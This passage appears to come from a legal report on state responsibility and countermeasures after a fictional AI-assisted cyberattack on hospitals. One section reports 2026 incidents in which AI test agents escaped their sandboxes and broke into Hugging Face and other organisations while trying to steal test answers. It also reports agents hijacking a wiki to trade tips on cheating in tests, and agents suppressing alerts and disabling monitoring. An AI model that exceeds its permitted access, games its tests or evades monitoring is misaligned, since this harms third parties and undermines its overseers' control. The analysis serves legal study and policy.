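The compute state might object that the attack only passed through its territory. International law has an old wartime rule on this. Under Article 8 of the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war, a neutral state need not stop the warring sides from using telegraph or telephone cables on its territory, even privately owned ones. If it does restrict their use, it must treat both sides alike. The same treaty forbids a warring state to set up its own wireless station on neutral territory to communicate with its forces, and the neutral state must not allow it.

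The treaty applies to wars between states, so it does not govern the student's attack, but the reasons behind Article 8 still make sense. No one could sensibly expect a cable company to read every telegram. Internet traffic is even harder to police, because networks split a message into packets that may take different routes, and if one country blocks them, other routes usually remain open. The *Tallinn Manual* concludes that a state through which an operation merely passes has a duty to act only if it knows about the operation and can take steps that would actually end it. Those conditions will seldom both be met.

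A rented server differs from a cable because the student's agents stayed on it for three hours, ran their tools there and could have stored stolen passwords on it. The company could also have disconnected it without affecting anyone else. The compute state could reply that Article 8 also covers privately owned equipment, and that a cloud company, like a telegraph company, serves anyone who pays. That is a fair argument against a duty to monitor customers, since neither company can inspect everything, but it does not excuse a state that received the address of a particular server and did nothing.

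### The compute state in the hospital case

Before the first notice, the state hosting the server had not breached any duty to stop the attack, because no official knew about the server and the cloud company's knowledge does not count as the state's. A claim that the state should have required identity checks would fail because there is no accepted standard. Even the United States, which had proposed such checks for its own security, does not seem to have adopted them.

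On the first morning, the adviser should write to the state that hosts the server, without waiting to identify the attacker. The notice should give the server's address and the times of the connections, and cite norms 13(c) and 13(h). It should ask the state to have the company preserve the disk and the login and payment records, then disconnect the server. If an American company owns the data centre, the adviser can also write to Washington. The login records may contain the student's home IP address, which would confirm what the AI company found, or they may lead only to a VPN in another country.

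A prompt reply could still help the hospitals, because taking the agents' server offline may give staff some time to look for any hidden way back into the network that the agents left. A compute state that arranges the shutdown within a day or two has done what could reasonably be expected.

Suppose instead that the compute state ignores the notice, the server stays online, and two months later the student uses it to close the hospitals again. If due diligence binds the compute state, this is a clear breach, because the state knew which machine it was and could have had it disconnected with one order to the company. Compensation would be harder to win, since the student could have rented another server the same afternoon. The claim would be stronger if the second attack used passwords still stored on the first server, because disconnecting it in time might then have prevented the attack.

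## When a company's own AI system does the hacking

The adviser's seventh question is about a case without the student. Suppose the hospitals closed because an AI company was testing one of its own models, and the model broke into their network although nobody had told it to attack anyone. Before the summer of 2026, a case like this would have been hypothetical.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement but, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes, did not know who was behind the agent or which model it ran on. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

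According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The models left that environment, broke into Hugging Face and got into accounts on other services. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling with its safeguards on, did some of it.

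Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and concluded that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to their test, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

The dates matter to a lawyer because they show what OpenAI could have known, and when:

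| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about one of the hacking tests. Staff on duty decide not to stop it. |
| 5 July | After a second alarm, OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Models reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the intrusion public. |
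| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its tests and tells Hugging Face. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research prototype. |

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that the company noticed only after someone notified the FBI.

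The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In three of them, Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company disclosed this on 30 July and blamed a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). That is about one run in 47,000, a low rate that can still produce several breaches when a company runs this many tests.

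### Lawsuits and investigations

American states acted first. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

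*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair answer to the lawsuit, but the American government would then find it harder to tell another country that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

The European Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It sent both companies requests for information after deciding that what they had volunteered was insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc adds that the Commission asked whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. Formal investigations could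 begin in December 2026 or slip to January.

The companies may have a defence. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers disagree about how to classify a model that leaves a closed test on its own. The Commission told the legal news service MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German lawmaker who helped to negotiate the Act, answered that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said nobody should read the exemption as creating a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents.

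The exemption looks weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was already selling the model, though not the version it was testing. It is harder to judge whether the exemption applies to the prototype.

These rules also apply to American companies. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the regulator can still reach a lab outside Europe, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers. But the Commission has this power because the companies want European customers. A victim state with a small market and no such law would have to ask the provider state for help.

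### Whose act it was

The July incident raised few diplomatic questions because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American. If the target had been a foreign hospital network, its government would first have asked whether the United States was behind the attack.

OpenAI is a private company, and nobody has suggested that officials directed its agents, so none of the rules that attribute private conduct to a state would apply. A state that supervises a company, or reviews its models before release, does not thereby control what those models do during a test.

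The answer would be different if a government had run the test. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of a government department, so if a model escaped from one of its tests and broke into a foreign hospital, the break-in would very probably count as Britain's act, even if no one involved had intended it.

A government could also hire a company to test a model's hacking ability. The company would be running the test on the state's instructions, but those instructions would not cover attacking a hospital. If the model broke into a hospital's network, the state could argue that this was an accident outside what it had asked for. That argument would be weaker if its officials had told the company to switch off the safeguards and had not asked how it would contain the model.

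Governments could choose a stricter rule, as they did for space. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. No similar treaty exists for advanced AI, but one would make the provider state directly responsible for an escaped model.

### An attack that nobody intended

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided to attack Hugging Face. This matters in criminal law because the basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intend to gain access and know it is unauthorised. HSF Kramer notes that no court has decided how this requirement applies to somebody running an autonomous agent.

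Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under its computer-crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm. The worm was an experimental program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988, and it spread out of control. A jury convicted him, and the appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. The cases differ in that Morris released his program on purpose.

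State responsibility has no general requirement of intent. Article 2 requires only attribution and breach. Under the International Law Commission's approach, whether a state of mind matters depends on the obligation. Genocide, for example, requires an intention to destroy a group. Many other obligations have no such requirement, so a state can breach them by accident.

In one precedent, Canada claimed that an accident had violated its sovereignty, without alleging any bad intention. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board came down over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. In 1981 the Soviet government agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability, though the settlement does not prove that Canada was right about sovereignty.

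The rule against intervention, by contrast, requires coercion, and most of the Tallinn experts thought a state must intend to coerce. A model's search for the answers to a test is not an attempt to make a government do anything.

To bring a claim against the provider state for failing to stop the attack, the victim state has to show that the attack would have been unlawful if the provider state had carried it out itself. An accident at a government laboratory that closed another country's hospitals would probably violate that country's sovereignty, but it would not be intervention. A victim state that shares Britain's view of sovereignty in cyberspace could therefore fail this test.

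### What the provider state could know and do

Due diligence does not depend on intent either, but it does depend on knowledge. The victim state has a better case here than with the stolen key, where neither the company nor the government had heard of the wrongdoer. When a company tests its own model, it chooses the model, decides which safeguards to switch off and receives the alarms. The government knows who the company is and can inspect it before anything goes wrong.

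The company's knowledge is still not the state's, so the American government learned nothing from the alarm that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June. If American law had required OpenAI to report it, the government would have had eleven days' warning before the models reached the internet. A provider state that knows about the July disclosures and still does not ask for such reports is choosing not to know, and that will be harder to excuse after a second incident.

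The lawsuits may also count against the United States. Under Article 4, the organs of a region or province are organs of the state, so international law treats the attorneys general of California and Alabama as organs of the United States. A foreign adviser could therefore argue that the United States knows what their investigations have found. This would show that it knew about the general danger, though not about the next escape.

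The provider state also has more power to prevent harm here. OpenAI stopped the prototype in a few days, and a government could have ordered it to do so. Preventing an escape is more certain to prevent an attack than locking out a thief, because no attacker is waiting to switch to another model. In the invented example of the stolen key, a rule that worked 60% of the time prevented only 18% of attacks. A rule that worked as often on escaping test systems would prevent 60% of attacks, so a court could find that the attack would probably not have happened if the provider state had done its job.

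This assumes that somebody notices in time. According to Boone, OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A provider state that relies entirely on a company's own alarms may be relying on alarms that the models can switch off.

### Telling foreign victims

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Many hospitals would not, and might need to hear about it from the company or its government.

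The *Corfu Channel* judgment, which held Albania responsible for not warning ships about the mines, supports a duty to warn. A provider state that learns that a local company's agents are inside a foreign hospital network is in a similar position, and could give a warning with little effort. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities would also require a state to notify others of an emergency without delay. The articles probably do not cover software, for the same reasons as in the student's attack, though an escaped model is more like the accidents they were meant for than a crime is. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, but have not adopted one for AI.

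Companies have also been slow to disclose such incidents. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a German website for software developers that they were only allowed to read. They posted about 18,000 messages there, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the agents were exchanging tips on how to cheat in the company's tests. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

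OpenAI said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company had treated the website case as a research finding about misbehaving models and the Hugging Face case as a security breach. The harm to a little-used website was far too small to support a claim between states. But the owner of a foreign website, or a foreign hospital, has no reason to care how the company classifies the incident.

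Reporting rules are stricter for the victim than for the developer. HSF Kramer points out that an organisation covered by the EU's cybersecurity rules must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, whether a person or an AI system caused it. The AI Act gives developers up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the regulator, or two days for the most serious. Nolan found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

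Hugging Face and OpenAI might have solved the July case sooner with earlier notice. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face login details in its own, so each company had half of the explanation. If the victim had been abroad, the evidence would have been split between two countries, and their governments would have been the obvious ones to combine it.

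### If the company had been Chinese

Schneier asked his readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thought this would have caused an international crisis. He is probably right about the politics, but the legal answer would be the same as for OpenAI, because a private company's accident is not an act of its home state, whether that is China or the United States.

States would find it much harder to agree on the evidence. An American government that traced an intrusion to a Chinese AI company would suspect espionage, and a statement that the model had escaped from a test would sound like an excuse. It might sometimes be one, since a state could use that story to deny an attack. A provider state that wants to be believed would have to let outsiders check. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and asked two research groups, METR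 and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. A foreign victim should ask for at least as much outside review, whether the company is American or Chinese.

Rival governments have not agreed on how such a check would work. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent over a decade on cyber discussions between the United States and China, says trust between the two countries is low. He expects them to agree on very little until a major incident forces them to. If he is right, they may not start working out how to tell an accident from an attack until such an incident, which would be a bad time to begin.

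### The hospitals and the test system

In a variant of the fictional case, the AI company in the provider state is testing a new model. The model leaves its test environment, concludes that the hospitals' network holds something it needs, and breaks in through the same rented server in the compute state. The hospitals close for four days, as before.

| Question | Student with a stolen key | Company's test system |
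|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | The student, whom the company's logs help to identify | The company's model, if the company's logs are complete and honest |
| Is it a state's act? | No | No, unless a state body ran the test |
| Which state did it come from? | The origin state | The provider state |
| Was a duty breached before the first notice? | No | Probably not, but weak regulation is a more serious charge |
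| What should follow the notice? | The origin state investigates the student | The provider state has the tests stopped and the records kept, and warns other victims |
| What must the compute state do? | Preserve the evidence and disconnect the server | The same |

In this case, the provider state has the origin state's duties as well as its own. It cannot object that the model only produced text while the attack came from somewhere else, because the company was also running the agents. But if no official knew of the test or of any earlier escape, the state did not knowingly allow the attack, and three hours left no time to warn its government.

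That could change if, two weeks earlier, the company had told the provider state's regulator that another of its models had left the same test environment, and the regulator had filed the report and let the tests continue. If due diligence binds the provider state, that state would have breached its duty before the hospitals closed, and the adviser could claim for the four days of cancelled operations. In the student's case, the victim state had no such claim until a second attack.

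The hospitals could also sue the AI company. HSF Kramer expects civil claims to raise fewer conceptual difficulties than criminal charges, because courts are used to judging whether a company took reasonable care with a dangerous test. A leading AI company might also be able to pay for four days of lost surgery across a whole country, which a student never could.

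## When countermeasures are lawful, and against whom

The adviser has not found a breach by any of the three foreign states, but each could still commit one by ignoring the victim state's letters. The eighth question is what the victim state could do then. Under Article 22 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a countermeasure is not wrongful if it meets the conditions in Articles 49 to 54. Those conditions are strict because a government that takes countermeasures decides for itself whether another state has broken the law. The International Law Commission acknowledged that governments could abuse this power, especially where one state is much stronger than the other.

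### Unfriendly but lawful

Ministers need no such justification for retorsion, which is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as limiting diplomatic contact, ending voluntary aid or imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids. Expelling a diplomat is also lawful, because diplomatic law allows it.

Retorsion does not require an earlier breach by the other state, so the victim state could use it against the origin state on the day it identified the student. It may also cut off aid purely to show its anger, so retorsion suits deterrence by punishment better than countermeasures do. In CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, which collects national positions, Norway suggests retorsion for a state that doubts its attribution, because the state would not be acting unlawfully if it were mistaken.

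The drawback is that a state can withhold only what it has no legal obligation to provide. A victim state that gives the origin state no aid and has promised it open trade has little it can threaten to withhold.

### What a lawful countermeasure requires

The target state must first have committed an internationally wrongful act that injured the state responding to it.

The response must then aim to make the target stop the wrongful act or repair the damage. Calling a measure a countermeasure is not enough to meet this condition. ILSA's *Countermeasures*, a compilation of the Commission's commentary and later decisions, includes a 2007 case in which Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States. The arbitrators rejected the defence because they found that Mexico had not introduced the tax to make the United States comply with the two countries' trade agreement.

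Before acting, the injured state must call on the other state to comply, and it must announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can do all three at about the same time. It may leave out the announcement and the offer if it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights. The Commission had in mind a state that might empty its accounts in the injured state's banks as soon as it received a warning.

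A countermeasure must be proportionate, or "commensurate with the injury suffered", given how serious the breach was and which rights it affected. It can differ in kind from the breach, so a government may respond to a cyber operation by suspending a treaty.

Two cases show how tribunals judge proportionality. In the 1970s France refused to let Pan Am change to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This was harsher, but the arbitrators accepted it because an important principle of American aviation policy was at stake. In the second case, Hungary wrongly abandoned a dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary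 of its fair share of the water.

Whatever the other state did, the injured state may not threaten or use force, infringe fundamental human rights or violate the protection of diplomats. For example, it could not lawfully close the other country's hospitals, even in response to the closure of its own. It must also follow any procedure the two states have agreed on for settling the dispute.

As far as possible, the injured state should choose measures it can undo, such as freezing the other government's money rather than deleting its tax records. It must end them once the other state complies. It must also suspend them if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, unless the other state is obstructing the court.

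### No countermeasure against the student

All these rules apply between states. A countermeasure suspends an obligation that one state owes another, and the victim state owes the student no such obligation. If it arrests the student at an airport, it is enforcing its criminal law, not taking a countermeasure.

But the student is still in the origin state. If the victim state's cyber unit broke into the student's computer and disabled it, most governments would say that this violated the origin state's sovereignty. The victim state could justify it as a countermeasure only if the origin state had itself broken international law. Denmark says that countermeasures must be directed at states, but that actions against a private person may sometimes form part of them. The origin state's own failure could therefore make it lawful to disable the student's computer, but the student's actions could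 not.

A government that shares Britain's view of sovereignty might not need to justify a minor intrusion as a countermeasure, since it may believe the intrusion breaks no rule, though the origin state may disagree.

### A state that lets attackers operate

CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* is a fictional worked example of a response to a state that does nothing about hackers. A country with advanced cyber capabilities has ignored several governments' requests for help. Hackers operating from its territory then disrupt air traffic control in a second country, causing a plane crash that kills many people. The second country asks the first to investigate and shut down the hackers' servers.

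Several days later, the second country says publicly that it has had no reply. The first country answers that it deals with all reasonable requests and that its laws do not let it interfere with private networks. A week later, someone floods hundreds of the first country's government servers with traffic. People can no longer get electronic prescriptions, file tax returns online or buy electronic tickets for public transport.

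CCDCOE assumes that the second country sent the traffic and that doing so would normally be unlawful. Its analysis then goes through the conditions:

1. There was a prior wrongful act, if due diligence is binding. The first country knew about the hackers by the time it received the request, at the latest, and did nothing. Its own laws are no excuse.
2. The second country's public statement may count as a demand to comply.
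3. The flooding has a lawful aim only if it is meant to make the first country act, and the second country has to stop once that happens.
4. The flooding is probably reversible, because services return when the traffic stops.
5. Proportionality is uncertain. Another attack could kill more people, but prescriptions and tickets have nothing to do with the hackers.
6. The flooding does not, on its face, breach any of the obligations that countermeasures must leave intact.

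The sixth answer seems generous, since people who need medicine depend on prescriptions. The Commission cited a UN committee's warning that governments should distinguish between pressuring a country's leaders and making its most vulnerable people suffer. A government complaining of harm to its own patients should be especially careful to make that distinction.

The third answer also has a problem, because nothing in the scenario indicates that the second country admitted sending the traffic. A government that does not know who is attacking it, or what they want, has no reason to change its behaviour. Britain argues that the law should not force a state to expose sensitive capabilities by announcing a countermeasure. That is reasonable when a secret operation stops an attack directly, but it cannot pressure a negligent government if it stays secret.

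### Proportionate to the failure or to the attack

In Scenario 06, the first country's wrongful act is its failure to respond, not the plane crash. Under Article 51, the second country's response must take into account the gravity of that act, and ignoring a letter is less serious than ordering an attack. On this argument, the response must be proportionate to the harm from the failure to act, which may be much less than the harm from the attack.

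The opposing argument is that Article 51 refers first to the injury, and the purpose of due diligence is to prevent injuries of this kind. If the origin state ignores the notice and the student closes the hospitals again, the second closure is arguably part of the injury its neglect caused. But the first closure is not, because the state did not yet know about the student.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each closure costs €40 million and that a police visit would have had a 50% chance of preventing the second. A countermeasure costing the origin state €80 million would make it pay for the first attack too, which it had no duty to stop. One costing €40 million would make it pay for the whole second closure, as if its neglect were entirely to blame. One costing €20 million would allow for the chance that the visit would have failed. Courts do not calculate this precisely, and the arbitrators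 in the Air France case accepted that they could only approximate.

The narrower reading fits the law better because it compares the response with what the state did wrong. Chircop proposes treating the attack itself as the negligent state's act, which would let the victim respond in proportion to the whole attack.

If the second attack never happens, the injury is even smaller. The victim state has lost a chance to catch the student and remains at risk. Temporarily suspending a cooperation agreement might be proportionate, but freezing the origin state's foreign reserves would not be.

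### The price of denying the duty

Some governments, including Britain and Canada, regard due diligence as only a voluntary norm, though Canada says it is still studying the question. If a foreign government shelters a hacker who has attacked one of these countries, the victim can respond with retorsion, but on its own view of the law it cannot take countermeasures for the foreign government's lack of due diligence.

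Some governments deny that states have a legal duty to stop hackers from using their territory. This weakens other states' claims against them, but it also weakens their own case for countermeasures against a state that neglects to stop an attack. That may have been worthwhile when most serious attacks came from governments, because the attack itself justified countermeasures. As more attacks come from individuals, the host state's neglect will often be the only breach that could justify countermeasures, and governments that deny the duty will find it harder to respond lawfully.

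Whether or not due diligence is a binding obligation, injured states could still take countermeasures over a breach of the Budapest Convention, such as an unjustified refusal to preserve data.

### When the attack is already over

The student's break-in lasted three hours, so there was no time to take countermeasures while it was happening. But the Commission allowed countermeasures after a wrong has ended if the responsible state refuses to make reparation. Otherwise, a state could avoid countermeasures by ending its wrongful act quickly.

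Denmark says that a state may take countermeasures only while the other state's illegal acts continue, and the United States said in 2021 that they must be suspended once the wrongful act has stopped. Finland thinks the procedure may need adjusting because a government may not learn who attacked it until the attack is over. Britain suggests that a series of short operations could together count as one wrongful act.

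This problem is smaller when the wrong is a failure to act, because CCDCOE treats such a failure as continuing until the state acts. If the origin state ignored a letter for months, the victim state could take countermeasures throughout.

The exception that lets states take urgent countermeasures without notice is less useful here. Britain, Israel, Norway and others say that states need not always give notice of a countermeasure in cyberspace, because the target could block it. But the origin state is in breach only if it knew about the student, and it will usually have learned of the student because the victim state told it. Giving notice of the countermeasure as well would then do little harm, unless the victim state plans to disable the student's computer and the origin state might warn the student.

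Governments also disagree about how far they may go in preparing countermeasures. Germany would allow a state to explore another state's networks to plan a countermeasure, provided the conditions for taking one are already met. Austria says a state may not plant malicious code in advance, because no wrong has yet occurred.

### Choosing the wrong state

CCDCOE's *Scenario 21* considers a state that disguises its attack as the work of a third country, so that the victim retaliates against the wrong government. The victim bears the risk of such a mistake, even if the mistake was reasonable, and the innocent state may respond with its own countermeasures.

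The U.S. Defense Department's top lawyer said in 2020 that officials often cannot tell in time whether an attack is wrongful and attributable to a state, and that countermeasures are unavailable in those cases.

This risk is smaller when the complaint is about neglect. To accuse the origin state of ordering the attack, ministers might have to rely on a forged message. To accuse it of ignoring a notice, they have to show that the attack came from its territory, that it received the notice and that it did nothing. A hacker could fake the attack's origin but would find it hard to fake a foreign ministry's silence. Choosing measures that are easy to reverse also reduces what the victim state will owe if it is wrong.

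### Help from other states

Many states could not carry out a cyber countermeasure even if they had the right to. Kiribati's delegate told the UN in July 2026 that the country had no capacity to deter an attack or retaliate (UN transcript). Article 54 leaves open whether other states may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured one. According to *Third-party countermeasures*, leaving the question open was a last-ditch compromise after a handful of influential states strongly opposed such a right.

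States had sometimes acted this way. After Argentina seized part of the Falkland Islands in 1982, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and members of the European Community imposed trade sanctions on Argentina at Britain's request. The Commission thought there was too little such practice to establish a clear right.

National positions published since then differ:

| View of countermeasures by uninjured states | Governments |
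|---|---|
| Allowed in support of an injured state | Estonia, Costa Rica |
| Allowed in limited cases, mainly for breaches of the most basic rules, such as the ban on aggression | Poland, Ireland, Austria |
| Open to the idea or undecided | New Zealand, Denmark, Britain |
| Not allowed, or too little practice to allow them | France, Canada |

Costa Rica has needed help itself. According to Chatham House, ransomware attacks between April and June 2022 crippled several of its public services, including the finance ministry's import and export controls.

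In the hospital case, the difference between the first two groups matters most. A state's failure to stop the student wrongs the victim state, not the international community as a whole, so an ally probably could not take countermeasures under the Polish, Irish and Austrian positions. It could under Estonia's and Costa Rica's, and might be able to under New Zealand's.

There is a good argument for letting allies help, because otherwise the right to take countermeasures mostly benefits powerful states, which need it least. But as Brazil has pointed out, powerful governments already have more scope to abuse countermeasures. If allies could join in, a small country might face countermeasures from several powerful governments at once, based on one government's evidence. If that evidence was wrong, every government that acted on it would have broken the law.

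Allies can help without taking countermeasures themselves. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* concludes that present law does not let uninjured states take countermeasures, but does let them assist the injured state if their help breaks no other rule. An ally could lend analysts or software, for example. Allies are also free to use retorsion. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, the victim state asks its allies for a joint public attribution, travel bans on the hackers, and collective countermeasures. The travel bans would usually count as retorsion, because states can usually refuse entry to foreigners without breaking international law.

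### The provider state and the compute state as targets

The victim state could take countermeasures against either of these states, but only for that state's own breach. An attacker's use of a company in that state is not enough.

The compute state is the more plausible target. If it ignored the notice and left the student's server running, the victim state could disconnect the server remotely. Switzerland says that countermeasures may, depending on the circumstances, include blocking the foreign computer that an attacker used. Disconnecting the server would be temporary and closely related to the breach. A strict reader of Article 49 could object that the victim state would be doing the compute state's job instead of making it act. But several governments accept measures that stop an attack directly. The Netherlands, for example, mentions shutting down systems that another state is using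 for an attack.

The main danger of a cyber countermeasure is to other people whose data is on the hardware it targets. Germany warns that cyber countermeasures are especially likely to have unwanted side effects because computer networks are so closely connected.

Countermeasures against the provider state would be harder to justify, because the duty to regulate AI companies is uncertain and the student could have used another model. They would also mostly affect the company. The Commission accepted that a company might lose business, or even go bankrupt, because of a countermeasure against its government. But in a 2008 case in ILSA's compilation, arbitrators held that Mexico could not use a countermeasure against the United States to take away rights that the trade agreement gave directly to investors. If the victim state has a similar treaty with the provider state and freezes the AI company's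 local assets, it may have to compensate the company even if its complaint against the provider state is justified.

Trade restrictions raise another problem if both states belong to the World Trade Organization. Members must use its procedures when they complain about a breach of its rules. The European Communities called it a "difficult question" whether countermeasures could justify breaking those rules.

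### The measures open after the hospital attack

| State | Alleged breach | Proved? | Measures open to the victim state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin state | Carrying out the attack | No, the student acted alone | Retorsion |
| Origin state | Failing to investigate after the notice | Only if it ignores the notice | Retorsion now. If it ignores the notice and due diligence is binding, countermeasures proportionate to the neglect |
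| Provider state | Failing to regulate the company or act on abuse | No | Requests for help and retorsion. Countermeasures would be doubtful even if it ignored a request |
| Compute state | Failing to have the server disconnected | Only if it ignores the notice | Retorsion now. If it ignores the notice and due diligence is binding, disconnecting the server |

If the origin state does not respond to the first letter within a reasonable time, the adviser should send a second. The first cannot serve as the demand that Article 52 requires, because the origin state had done nothing wrong when it received that letter. The second letter should identify the duty the origin state has breached, ask it to investigate the student, describe the proposed countermeasure and offer to negotiate. If ministers then suspend a cooperation agreement and the origin state's police begin a serious investigation,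 ministers will normally have to restore the agreement, even if the public is still angry about the hospitals.

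## Acting when no state is responsible

A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has done wrong, and in the hospital attack there may be no such state. The student acted alone, and the origin, provider and compute states may all answer the adviser's letters promptly and in good faith. The adviser's ninth question is what the victim state may still do to protect itself. It can always ask the other governments for help. If that fails, it can plead necessity, and in theory it could claim self-defence.

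### Asking first

Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that has validly consented to an act cannot treat it as wrongful, as long as the act stays within the terms of the consent. If the compute state agrees to let the victim state's technicians disable the student's server, the technicians may not also copy the files of the cloud company's other customers. Most governments would rather order the company to disable the server, in which case no foreign official enters the network.

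Only the government can give this consent. A cloud company can switch off its own machine, but it cannot waive its country's rights by inviting a foreign state in. The Budapest Convention makes a narrow exception for evidence, allowing police in one member country to read data stored in another if the person lawfully entitled to disclose it agrees. That person will often be the customer, and the student is unlikely to agree.

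Police forces now carry out large joint operations this way. On 12 November 2026 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that nine countries had seized 235 servers and 257 internet domains behind three malware kits (Otto 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The countries were Bulgaria, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Moldova, the Netherlands, Poland, Britain and the United States. One of the kits, Gootloader, spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites, and the US Justice Department links it to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. Police also cleaned 681 infected websites and recovered the stolen login details of 6.4 million people.

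The Dutch police took down the Gootloader servers, which were in the Netherlands, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). Police who seize a server in their own country under their own law need no excuse under international law.

But such operations are slow, and criminals rebuild. Gootloader had been causing losses since 2018. Police had seized servers used by StealC, another of the kits, in June, and the Dutch police then kept watching for new ones. By November, 102 new servers had been found, and the Dutch had removed 80 of them. Investigators have far less to find when a student rents one server for three hours.

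A joint takedown would do more against the student's suppliers. Criminals used StealC to take passwords and other credentials from infected computers and resell them, and they can sell stolen API keys the same way.

### Does switching off a server need an excuse?

If the compute state does not answer in time, the victim state could break into the server and disable it from a distance, which people call hacking back. It needs a legal excuse only if this breaches an obligation. The obligation most likely to matter is respect for the compute state's sovereignty, and governments disagree about what that forbids. Kurosaki sorts their positions by how much protection they give a state's networks:

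| Position | Who holds it | Blocking the student's server for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access by a state is a violation | France, Austria, the African Union | A violation |
| Only some effects are violations: physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions | The Tallinn experts, Japan, most other Western governments | Disputed, because the machine works again afterwards |
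| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule in cyberspace | Britain | Lawful unless it amounts to intervention |
| No clear position | United States | Unclear |

The United States has deliberately left unclear when a cyber operation without a state's consent violates that state's sovereignty. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that government lawyers were still studying the question, as Visek (2025) recalls in *International Law and Cyberspace*. The 2021 American statement went little further, saying that such an operation could break international law "in certain circumstances".

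Under the effects-based view, much depends on the method. Cutting a server's connection for a day leaves it intact, while wiping its disk destroys the customer's data. Lahmann (2020), in *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity*, reports that German planners have considered making an attacker's server overheat until its parts melt.

The adviser should check what both governments have published and, to be safe, have a legal excuse ready. A victim state that has accepted the French view cannot easily call its own hacking lawful. One that shares Britain's view will find it harder to object when somebody disables a server in one of its own data centres.

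### The conditions for necessity

Article 25 supplies one. A state may plead necessity for an act that would otherwise be unlawful if

- the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril,
- it does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community,
- the obligation does not itself rule out the plea, and
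- the state has not contributed to the emergency.

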